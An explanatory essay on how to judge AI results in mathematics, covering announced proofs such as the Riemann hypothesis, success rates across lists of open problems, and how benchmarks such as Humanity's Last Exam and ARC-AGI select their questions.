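On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day the volunteers and organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. They checked the proof itself with several separate programs.

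*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge had been drawn to the problem since his student days. By his own account, he started with an easier version of the question, then steered the work towards a setting where he might be able to combine two ideas. Claude made a key suggestion near the end. There was no conventional paper when the proof was announced. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that, according to Alpöge, the proof took up more than 250,000 pages. Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that he did not disclose how much of Anthropic's computing power he used.

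At least two earlier AI attempts on the hypothesis are on record. Claude failed to prove it in August, and OpenAI's agents tried in September because it was one of the open Millennium problems, before OpenAI moved its resources to Navier–Stokes. Anyone who treated those failures as a measure of what AI could do would have been wrong within three months.

### Tao's four weaknesses

Tao gave a public lecture on AI at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, before the last two of these announcements. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) has a video of it. In the essay based on the lecture, Tao observes that few data points on AI in mathematics come from controlled conditions. He names four weaknesses: reporting bias, undisclosed costs, an unknown amount of human guidance, and contamination.

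Reporting bias can arise even when nobody has a commercial motive. Tao (2026) explained in a January post that people who try an AI tool on an open problem and get nowhere have little reason to say so. If they do, the news is less likely to spread on social media than news of a success. Readers who follow the subject online would therefore see a disproportionate share of successes even if solvers published every failure.

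Costs are hard to interpret even when a developer discloses part of them. OpenAI reported that its agents produced about 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) across all the problems in the September effort, and about 130 billion in solving Navier–Stokes. OpenAI did not give a price. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million. The larger figure is a better estimate of the cost of such a result, because OpenAI could not have known at the start which problem its agents would solve.

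Human guidance changes what a success shows about an AI's ability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that the proof needed months of direction from an exceptionally talented mathematician, and that current AI could not have found it alone. The first point is a fair correction to people who imagined that Alpöge typed in a request and waited. The second goes further than the evidence, since a guided success doesn't show that an unguided attempt would have failed. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's staff chose where to send the agents, suggested which version of the problem to attack and passed useful ideas between groups, using another AI system, Codex, to gather those ideas from the agents' own work. This was substantial guidance, but OpenAI's account mentions no human contribution to the central mathematical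 argument.

Contamination is the hardest weakness to assess. Problem 333 is simple because a complete solution was already in print. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a known solution to combining known techniques in a new way, which can amount to legitimate research. They add that experts may need a long time to tell a new idea from repackaged ones. In OpenAI's case, the possible source of contamination was user data, a less familiar route. Alpöge and Buckmaster had used OpenAI's products, and OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that data from their use, with identifying details removed, had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It also noted that its proofs differ significantly from theirs.

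Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth weakness to Tao's four, which is that nobody systematically gives different models the same problems. An announcement shows that one model had an ability by a certain date, but an earlier or rival model may have had it too and never been tested on the problem.

### Old problems and neglected ones

The length of time a problem has been open doesn't measure its difficulty, though news reports often treat it as if it did. According to The Decoder, Tao objects that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that mathematicians never seriously studied many of the easier ones. If a problem was open for 50 years, mathematicians may have spent that time trying to solve it, or hardly anyone may have read the old paper it appeared in.

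After AI had helped solve about fifty Erdős problems, Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that almost all of them had essentially no literature. Erdős had posed them once or twice, and perhaps a few people had tried them casually and written nothing down. The solutions often combined an obscure technique with another published result.

The number of papers about a problem is therefore a better sign of difficulty than its age, though still a rough one. The problems solved later had attracted more work. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the unit distance conjecture and Erdős problems 146 and 183 were famous in their fields and had been the subject of numerous papers and partial results. Bloom had previously criticised the use of his site as a benchmark, partly because so many of its problems were obscure, but he and Adamczewski call these three solutions a "watershed moment".

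Tao also saw a trade-off between how much of the work AI did and how difficult or novel the solution was. At one end were short proofs that AI found entirely by itself, mostly with standard techniques. Next came improvements AI made to existing solutions, then collaborations in which it supplied key calculations or steps. At the other end were difficult research papers that people wrote by mostly traditional means, with AI helping on code, pictures or references.

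Selection explains part of this pattern. Automated runs are easy to scale up, so people use them on long lists of obscure problems, many of which have simple solutions. Mathematicians have limited time and spend it on problems they care about. Suppose a model working alone had a 2% chance of solving any problem, obscure or famous. If someone ran it on 600 obscure problems and 20 famous ones, it would solve 12 of the obscure ones on average and most likely none of the famous ones. Mathematicians working with the same model on the 20 famous problems might solve several. The model's solo solutions would look much simpler than the joint ones, even though it was no worse at famous problems than at obscure ones.

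Tao called this only a partial explanation, and in January 2026 there was probably also a real difference in ability. He estimated then that only one or two per cent of the remaining open Erdős problems were simple enough for AI to solve with minimal human help. The trade-off has since weakened. The Riemann proof still fits it, because the result was very hard and involved a great deal of human direction, but the Navier–Stokes proof does not fit it well.

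### What one proof can settle

One verified proof is enough to settle some questions, such as whether AI can solve problems that have defeated generations of mathematicians. The announcements of 2026 refuted a series of claims about AI's limits. After the early Erdős results, sceptics could still say that AI solved only problems nobody had worked on, but the unit distance result refuted that. In July they could still suggest that AI was good mainly at finding counterexamples to famous conjectures, until the Riemann hypothesis result refuted that too.

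Tao frames the question of AI's mathematical ability as a template, with blanks for which tools are used, at what expense, with how much supervision, on which tasks, and how often and how well they work. A single proof by AI establishes only the weakest versions of the claim that AI can do mathematics, and leaves the stronger ones open. The weak versions still matter, because if even they were false, Tao writes, mathematicians could carry on largely as before.

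A system's best results may matter more to the progress of science than its success rate. Once mathematicians have one proof of a theorem, they can build on it permanently, however many attempts failed first. Tao put the success rate of AI tools on Erdős problems in January at one or two percent, but pointed out that with over 600 problems outstanding, this still gave an impressively large number of contributions. Patel took the argument further, telling Tao that once an AI system reaches a certain level, people can run it on every problem within its reach at once, which they can't do with a human mathematician. Tao agreed that AI excels at breadth, and thought that mathematicians should collect much broader classes of problems to take advantage of this.

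The same argument applies to risk. Someone who wants a harmful result from an AI system can try many times and keep the one attempt that works, provided they can recognise it, so an average over ordinary attempts would understate the danger. After the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, argued that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including the improvement of AI itself. The proof doesn't establish whether the methods will generalise that far, but a low average score wouldn't be a good reason to dismiss the concern.

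Yudkowsky also addressed selection, in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He wrote that until then it had been reasonable to ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easier for it. The Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign, so it could not have been chosen afterward because AI had solved it. This is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking. The Navier–Stokes problem was on a public list too, and these are two of the six Millennium problems that were open at the start of September. Because the laboratories did not write that list, it is a better denominator than a count of announcements. But six problems is a very small sample, and the solvers concentrated enormous effort where they saw the best chance.

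A mathematician who wants to know whether AI will help with their next problem needs a success rate, which famous proofs don't provide. Tao told Patel that he expected AI to solve some prestigious problems to great publicity, but to succeed only 1% or 2% of the time when people then tried the same tools on their own favourite problems. The first part of his prediction has come true. He gave those percentages when models were much weaker, so they may well be too low now. To find out by how much, someone would have to count successes and failures on problems like the mathematician's own.

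### What laboratories should disclose

Mathematicians have started to ask for those counts. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, recommends that papers include a section on the tools and computing resources behind them. On 29 September, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) asked for more in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group drew on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians, prompted by an OpenAI announcement that many results existed, which gave no details of them. AGMAI would prefer laboratories not to test advanced problems on private models at all, and its recommendations are for those that do.

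For each result that the people who prompted the AI do not understand, AGMAI wants the laboratory to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. The laboratory should also document how it came to use AI on that problem. If it releases many results at once, it should explain how it chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models tried and failed to solve.

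These rules would address most of Tao's concerns, and OpenAI's October release of 372 results did come with statistics on the problems it had attempted. But a laboratory has to decide which of its failures were on "comparable" problems, meaning ones as hard as those it solved, and human judgements of difficulty are a poor guide to which problems are hard for AI. A full list of attempted problems would let outsiders judge this themselves. The request for a count of failures also applies only to releases of many results. A laboratory that published one famous proof at a time would have to explain why it had tried that problem, but would not have to say how many other famous problems its models had failed to solve.

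## Attempts on whole lists of open problems

When a group runs an AI system on every problem in a list and publishes the full count, readers can see how often the system fails. Several groups did this in 2026 with research problems in mathematics, and their success rates range from under 1% to about 70%. The groups chose their problems in very different ways, which may explain some of the range, but they also used different models, spent different amounts and accepted different kinds of answer.

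### Working through the Erdős problems

In January 2026, Google DeepMind's team ran a system called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems listed as open, whether or not they looked important or promising. Its four new solutions give a rate of 0.6%. Including the nine forgotten solutions would triple the rate to 1.9%, but those problems were listed as open by mistake, since they had already been solved when the team started.

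Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of such attempts, including failures. It suggests a success rate of one or two per cent, the same as Tao's estimate that January. That rate is close to Aletheia's result, and both figures are for early-2026 models working on a list with many obscure problems.

Tsoukalas and colleagues used an agent that writes its proofs in Lean. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, it tried all 353 statements from Erdős problems that contributors had by then translated into Lean for Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures library, and resolved nine, or 2.5%. The list was whatever the contributors had chosen to translate, so nobody picked the statements to suit the agent or to defeat it. But statements that are easy to express in Lean may also be easier to prove in it.

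The count is nine only if each statement is treated as a separate problem. The nine statements belong to seven Erdős problems, and the agent settled four of these outright. The fifth depends on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third. The agent settled two of the sixth problem's three parts and only a variant of the seventh, so both remain open. A press release could truthfully report nine statements settled, progress on seven problems, or four problems solved.

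Tsoukalas and colleagues also used AI to translate conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public catalogue of number sequences. The OEIS Open benchmark contains 492 of these. Adamczewski and Bloom consider their mathematical significance uncertain. A high score is therefore hard to interpret, since a conjecture in a catalogue may be open only because nobody has tried to prove it. On OEIS Open, giving models a more elaborate agent set-up and an offline library of papers did not change their accuracy compared with a basic agent.

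### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch AI asked Bloom for his favourite unsolved problems in order to separate the important ones from the obscure ones. He chose 68, about a tenth. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if a person found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. Bloom had no target number and set no upper limit on difficulty, and he describes the choice as "very personal and subjective".

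Some of the 68 conjectures are related, so one discovery could settle several of them. Three concern the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a conjecture for each. A proof of one would disprove the other two, so that proof could add more than four percentage points to a score. Another seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers where no two pairs have the same sum. Bloom thinks it unlikely that one new idea would settle all seven, but he doesn't rule it out.

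Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access, but they could run code and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A model succeeded if it proved or disproved the conjecture in Lean and a program called Comparator accepted the proof.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, proved problem 126 for $247 and disproved problem 74 for $218. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none of the problems.

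Astra also disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", but this cost $405, well over the intended limit. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices at the time, so the testing software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which are about half as high, and did not stop Astra at the limit. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs afterwards and left this solution out of the score. They were right to keep to the budget they had set, but the decision lowered Astra's score from three problems (4.4%) to two (2.9%).

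Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once: the original two, problem 1, and problems 548 and 571. The total cost was over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The benchmark run had cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem.

These repeats help show whether Astra has a small chance on every problem or a good chance on a few. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. It solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three each. It made 172 attempts on another 56 conjectures, between two and five on each, and solved none of them. If Astra had the same chance on every problem, it would almost never solve one in all six attempts. Its 3% score comes from two problems that it solves reliably at these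 budgets, and its average chance per attempt on the 56 unsolved conjectures is probably below 2%.

Requiring a Lean proof probably lowers every model's score. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, especially if the argument relies on standard results missing from Lean's library. Epoch AI gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI's model disproved in 18 pages of ordinary mathematical writing. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the library lacked one deep result. A benchmark that requires Lean proofs therefore favours problems that models can solve with elementary methods.

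AI systems or people had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%) by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark. OpenAI's October release solved many of them at once. The list had not changed since August, but the 25% counts solutions from every source and at any cost, so it is not a score for any one model.

Bloom's list leaves out part of AI's record, because he could choose only from problems still open in August, after AI had solved the unit distance conjecture and a few others. He roughly estimated that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by then. If those had been on the list, AI's total after the first benchmark run would have been between five of 71 and seven of 73, or 7% to 10%. This wouldn't be a fair score for Astra, because other models solved some of the earlier problems under unknown conditions.

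The same thing will happen to later models if Epoch AI drops solved problems to prevent contamination. For a model whose training data runs past the end of October, at most 51 of the 68 problems will remain, the ones nobody had solved. A future model could be far better than Astra and still solve only 2 of the 51, a score of about 4%. For a fair comparison, Epoch AI would have to run older models on the same 51 problems.

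### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

OpenAI's October release, which came from the internal model behind its Navier–Stokes proof, covers far more of mathematics. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 results (about 234) as full solutions and another 27% (about 100) as solutions of special cases. The success rate on the roughly 4,000 problems is 9.3% if every published result counts, but 5.9% if only full solutions do.

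When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. Counting only those results would be closer to the standard that FrontierMath Erdős applies, and would give a rate of about 3.9%. This figure was a minimum, because OpenAI planned to add more Lean proofs. By the same date, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 had needed repairs, too few to change the overall rate much.

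Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI wrote that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. That estimate covers only the successful attempt. OpenAI made almost 11 attempts per published result, so if the failed attempts cost the same, each published result cost roughly $1,000 to $11,000. The top of that range is close to the $10,000 per solution in the FrontierMath Erdős run, although the problems and the standard of proof were different.

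The model may also have changed during testing. In September OpenAI wrote that it had been training the model since 28 August and that its performance was still improving. A success rate over 4,000 problems could therefore combine results from weaker and stronger versions.

Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, citing a post by Elliot Glazer. Readers can't compare the two percentages without the list of problems behind the 45%. A laboratory could reach 45% by solving nine of 20 problems it had picked as promising, or by solving 1,800 of 4,000. A fall from 45% to 9% could come entirely from a move to a longer and harder list.

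Leech and colleagues report that the results cover 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. That is 18%, about twice the 9% rate on the whole list of 4,000, so the 9% rate does not mean that the model did worse on the famous problems. Bloom's list may show the same pattern. If the release fully solved only five of his 68 problems, that would be 7%, already more than the 5.9% rate of full solutions overall.

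Selecting problems for their importance might therefore have made this model look better, although such problems are usually hard for people. Possible reasons are that important problems have a large literature for a model to draw on and that OpenAI may have put more effort into them. OpenAI did so at least once, since a major result on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from its standard procedure.

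### Problems with known solutions or checkable answers

First Proof is a challenge built on problems that arose in mathematicians' own research and that they have already solved. Each has a short proof that had never appeared in print or online, so every problem is known to have an answer, and a model can't have memorised it.

The first round took place in February 2026, with ten problems and a week to solve them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten, and researchers and amateurs also made attempts. The organisers did not restrict how people used AI. They also did not grade the answers, so the round has no official success rate. Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, wrote that the immediate takeaway was that AI is "not about to replace mathematicians", which is a broad conclusion to draw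 from ten problems.

For the second round, which ran from March to June, the organisers themselves tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that academic teams had built on publicly available models. One team was from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, one from UCLA and one from Princeton. Thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing who had written them, two or three to each. They also judged novelty, clarity and the accuracy of citations, and could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. At least one submission passed on seven of the ten problems. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best system got six or seven right.

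This is about 20 times Astra's rate on Bloom's list, even though Astra is newer than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. GPT-5.5, from the same generation as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, solved none of Bloom's problems. The most obvious explanation is selection, since First Proof includes only questions that somebody has answered with a short proof, while Bloom looked for questions that nobody had managed to answer. Checking also matters, because a referee can accept an ordinary written argument that Comparator would reject. With only ten problems, a score of seven also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 35% to 93%.

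HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems instead include only problems whose answers a computer program can check. The answer to each of HorizonMath's 101 problems is a formula that matches a known value, a better solution to an optimisation problem, or an object that nobody has been able to construct. FrontierMath: Open Problems had grown from 14 problems to 50 by the time Adamczewski and Bloom described it. They point out that this rule excludes the vast majority of open problems, which require a proof of a general statement.

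The website Aigazine reports scores for a 100-problem benchmark from Oxford, apparently HorizonMath. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3% each. The benchmark includes some easier problems within human reach, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved half of those but only two of the unsolved problems. These figures imply that five of its seven successes came from a group of about ten easier problems, and that it solved about 2% of the unsolved ones. The other two models solved 30% of the easier group, which would account for their entire 3%.

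A program that checks answers can confirm a solution, but usually can't show that no solution exists. Adamczewski and Bloom report an estimate that 10% to 40% of the questions in FrontierMath: Open Problems have no solution of the required form. If a model solved 10 of the 50 questions, its score would be 20%, but it would have solved 22% to 33% of the solvable ones. The programs can also be wrong. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their checking programs didn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

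Epoch AI sells access to these checking programs, and so far only OpenAI has bought it. A developer with access can test many candidate solutions in private and announce one that passes, so outsiders could not tell from the solution alone how many attempts it took. In September 2026, Epoch AI changed its policy on problems that people and AI solve together. Anyone tracking how many problems AI has solved would need to know which policy applied at each date.

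### Comparing the rates

The table sets the success rates beside the rules that produced the lists.

| Attempt | How the problems were chosen | Attempted | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, January 2026 | Erdős problems with the label "open" | 700 | 4 new | 0.6% |
| Ivanisvili and Seven's database, January 2026 | Erdős problems | – | – | 1–2% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | All Erdős statements then available in Lean | 353 statements | 9 | 2.5% |
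| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | Bloom's choice of important and difficult problems | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| The same, after repeated attempts | Same list | 68 | 5 | 7.4% |
| The same, solved by anyone by 29 October 2026 | Same list | 68 | 17 | 25% |
| OpenAI's October 2026 release | Research problems from many fields | about 4,000 | 372, of which about 234 fully | 9.3%, or 5.9% fully |
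| HorizonMath, GPT-5.4 Pro | Answers a program can check, including some easier problems | about 100 | 7, of which 2 were unsolved | 7% |
| First Proof, second round, best system | Contributors' own solved but unpublished problems | 10 | 6 or 7 | 60–70% |

The gaps between these rates are not reliable evidence of selection effects. Aletheia solved 0.6% of a list full of obscure problems, and Astra solved 2.9% of a list of hard, important ones. But Astra is a much newer model and had a different budget, so the comparison doesn't show that important problems are easier for AI. The three rows for FrontierMath Erdős cover the same problems, yet the share solved rose from 2.9% to 25% in about two months, as people made more attempts and used other models. Most of the other gaps in the table are smaller than that.

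Measuring the selection effect would require running the same model on both a curated set and a random sample from the same list, with the same budget and method of checking. None of the attempts in the table did this. Bloom's list would be a good place to start, since it leaves out nearly 590 of the open problems on his website. A random sample of 68 of those would cost up to about $20,000 at $300 each, although many would first need to be stated in Lean.

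But a sample of that size might not show whether Bloom's choice of problems affected the score. If Astra solved seven of the random problems and two of Bloom's, luck alone would still produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. Running the model on all the problems Bloom left out would measure the effect directly. It would cost at most about $176,000, which is less than Epoch AI spent on its attempts with Astra.

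The table also has no results for people. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the leading AI systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. A 9% success rate doesn't count against that claim, because no mathematician could attempt 4,000 research problems across so many fields, let alone in three hours each. But a specialist who spent years on a single famous conjecture might be more likely to solve it than a model with a $300 budget, and none of these tests compares the two.

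### Erdős problems as a sample of mathematics

Erdős was a leading figure in number theory and combinatorics, and his problems come mostly from those and related fields. Bloom's 68 problems include many about whole numbers, networks and arrangements of points, but none about differential equations, the field of the Navier–Stokes problem. Epoch AI expects progress on the list to correlate at least somewhat with progress in mathematics generally, but calls the inference "not airtight".

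Many Erdős problems also take only a sentence or two to state. This makes them easier to translate into Lean than problems that need a long chain of definitions, and it may suit AI systems in other ways. Such a bias would make AI's success rate higher on these problems than on the rest of mathematics. But most of the problems Bloom picked had received a great deal of attention in recent decades. An ordinary open question in a specialised field may have received much less, and could be easier for a model that knows the field's literature.

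The list of open Erdős problems changes as AI systems work on it. People had begun to try AI on these problems by early 2025 and were doing so on a large scale by the end of that year. The problems still open after that have had far more AI attempts than a typical open problem, and the easiest ones for AI have probably already been solved. A newer model could therefore solve a smaller share of the remaining problems than an older model solved of the original list, even if the newer model is better at mathematics.

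OpenAI's 4,000 problems cover a wider range of fields than Erdős's, so they are more useful for a claim about mathematics as a whole. But OpenAI chose which problems to give its own model, while Erdős chose his long before anyone could use them to test AI. An outside group could get both advantages by collecting open problems from many fields and drawing a random sample, though it would still have to decide what counts as a problem and where to look.

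Even a perfect sample of open problems would represent only part of mathematical research, because somebody has already come up with the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that Erdős was celebrated as much for his questions as for his theorems. They also quote the mathematician Daniel Litt on lemmas, which are intermediate results on the way to a larger theorem. He finds that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them".

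## Benchmarks whose questions were chosen for difficulty or easy marking

Testing AI on open problems takes a lot of work, because confirming a solution may require experts or a long Lean proof. Most benchmarks instead use questions whose answers somebody already knows. This makes marking easy and lets designers try each question on existing models before deciding whether to keep it.

### How Humanity's Last Exam dropped questions

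Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in over a hundred subjects. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it because leading models were scoring over 90% on older tests. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes.

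*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used *adversarial filtering*, keeping only questions that chosen models answer wrongly. Before a contributor could submit a question, an automatic check put it to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, as well as o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. Every model had to fail a question that called for an exact answer, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed.

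The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to expert reviewers. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports that 6,000 candidates remained after review. The organisers chose the 2,500 public questions and a private set from these. After the release, they removed questions that models could answer only with a web search, if the answer was easy to find.

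### Low first scores and a built-in rise

When the exam came out in early 2025, the four main models used to filter its questions scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1). Phan and colleagues write that such low scores are "partially by design". About 57,000 of the 70,000 attempts to submit a question never reached a reviewer, presumably in most cases because a model had answered correctly. Some attempts were probably new versions of an earlier question, so the share that never reached a reviewer isn't the models' success rate. But the models could apparently answer many questions that experts expected them to get wrong, and the published scores leave those questions out.

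The models used to filter the questions scored above zero partly because their answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some of their failures were bad luck. Also, a multiple-choice question could be included even if one of the models had answered it correctly, and such questions make up 24% of the exam. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

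Even large changes in score can be misleading. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions. Models A and B can each answer 400 of them, including 250 that both can answer. A designer removes every question that A can answer, which leaves 600. A now scores 0%, while B answers 150 and scores 25%. If B came out a year after A, this would look like rapid progress, though both models can answer 40% of the original questions.

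Suppose a model C can answer the same 400 questions as A and another 60. C scores 46% on the full list, the highest of the three, but only 10% on the filtered list, well behind B. The filter therefore penalises models that resemble A as well as A itself.

Scores on the real exam have risen a lot. The *Nature* paper reports 25.3% for GPT-5, and Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page from a company that tests AI models, lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model, reports 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 with tools such as web search. Measuring how much of the rise since the first scores came from filtering the questions would require running old and new models on the rejected ones. The rise from GPT-5 to Fable 5 is better evidence of progress because neither model was used to filter the questions, although new models may share some weaknesses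 with older ones from the same company.

### The penalty for filter models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how filtering test questions affects model rankings. They filtered the test questions from four language benchmarks with each of 18 language models in turn. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representation of the text, removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process on the rest. Then they tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining questions.

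On one benchmark, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. When the strongest model was used as the filter, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. Almost every model fell in the rankings when it was the filter, usually by several places, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter, partly because the filtered scores were so close that a few questions could change a model's rank.

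Phang and colleagues found signs of the same penalty in benchmarks where people write questions to fool a particular model, but they had data for only two such models. Their main experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, each trained for the task in question, so the penalty for today's much larger models may be bigger or smaller. Humanity's Last Exam used several filter models from three companies, which should spread the penalty more evenly, but its first results don't show whether it did. Grok 2, which was not a filter, scored 3.0%, between two models that were, and nobody knows how the three would have ranked on the unfiltered questions.

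Phang and colleagues also found that filtering favours questions whose answers people disagree about, and using several filters would not fix this. Some of these questions may be truly difficult, while others are ambiguous or have the wrong official answer. A question with a wrong official answer passes the filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked as having failed.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers, and models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps all 50 faulty questions but only 190 sound ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21% before any reviewer has looked at them.

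Expert review can remove many errors, but reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to check a full solution if this would take more than five minutes. In a later audit, experts disagreed with the official answers to an estimated 15.4% of the public questions, and about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. Some of the disputed answers may be right, but if all of them were wrong, a system that answered every public question correctly would score only about 85%.

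### Tasks that people find easy

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks made of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), François Chollet and colleagues tested the puzzles on people and kept those that at least two people solved within two attempts. They also removed puzzles that simple search programs had solved in an earlier contest. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored 95.0%.

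Keeping only puzzles that somebody has solved guarantees that people as a group can do all of them, though any one person may fail many. Removing puzzles that programs can solve lowers the scores of similar programs. A benchmark built this way is good evidence that some tasks are easy for people and hard for AI, but it can't show how common such tasks are.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that when the benchmark launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, as Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

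The games did not get easier in those eight months, so the improvement on them is real, but its speed is harder to interpret. A score near zero doesn't show how close models were to solving the games. And if most of the games depend on the same few skills, a model that acquires those skills will start solving many of them at once.

The set-up also changed the same model's score by 30 points. OpenAI had already reported 99.9% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra with its own software. It said that it had changed two settings to match real use better and that the changes did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing models, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on it, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The adapted set-up is a better guide to what OpenAI's customers can get from its model. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation described the earlier GPT-6 Astra result as "effectively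 reaching human parity on the benchmark", a claim that is limited to that benchmark.

### Hand-picked failures

In 2024 many people shared screenshots of chatbots that counted two r's in the word "strawberry", which has three. A model receives text as tokens, which often contain several letters, so its input doesn't directly show how a word is spelled. The failures were real, but they were hand-picked, like the successes that companies announce. Few people post a screenshot of a correct count, and a reader seldom learns how many times the person asked. If a model miscounts once in 1,000 attempts and a million people each try once, about 1,000 of them could post a genuine screenshot of the mistake.

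A single failure matters when one mistake would do serious harm, for instance in software that issues payments without human review. But one failure doesn't show that the system will fail at harder tasks. Training a model to spell "strawberry" removes a famous failure but doesn't necessarily teach the model to count letters in other words.

Humanity's First Exam, the benchmark of simple prompts, started from failures of this kind. Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected widely shared mistakes from social media, sorted them by the skill involved and wrote new prompts for each skill. They tried each prompt four times on each of five models and kept it only if any of the 20 answers was wrong. This filter is much weaker than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being correct, the prompt would still pass the filter 46% of the time.

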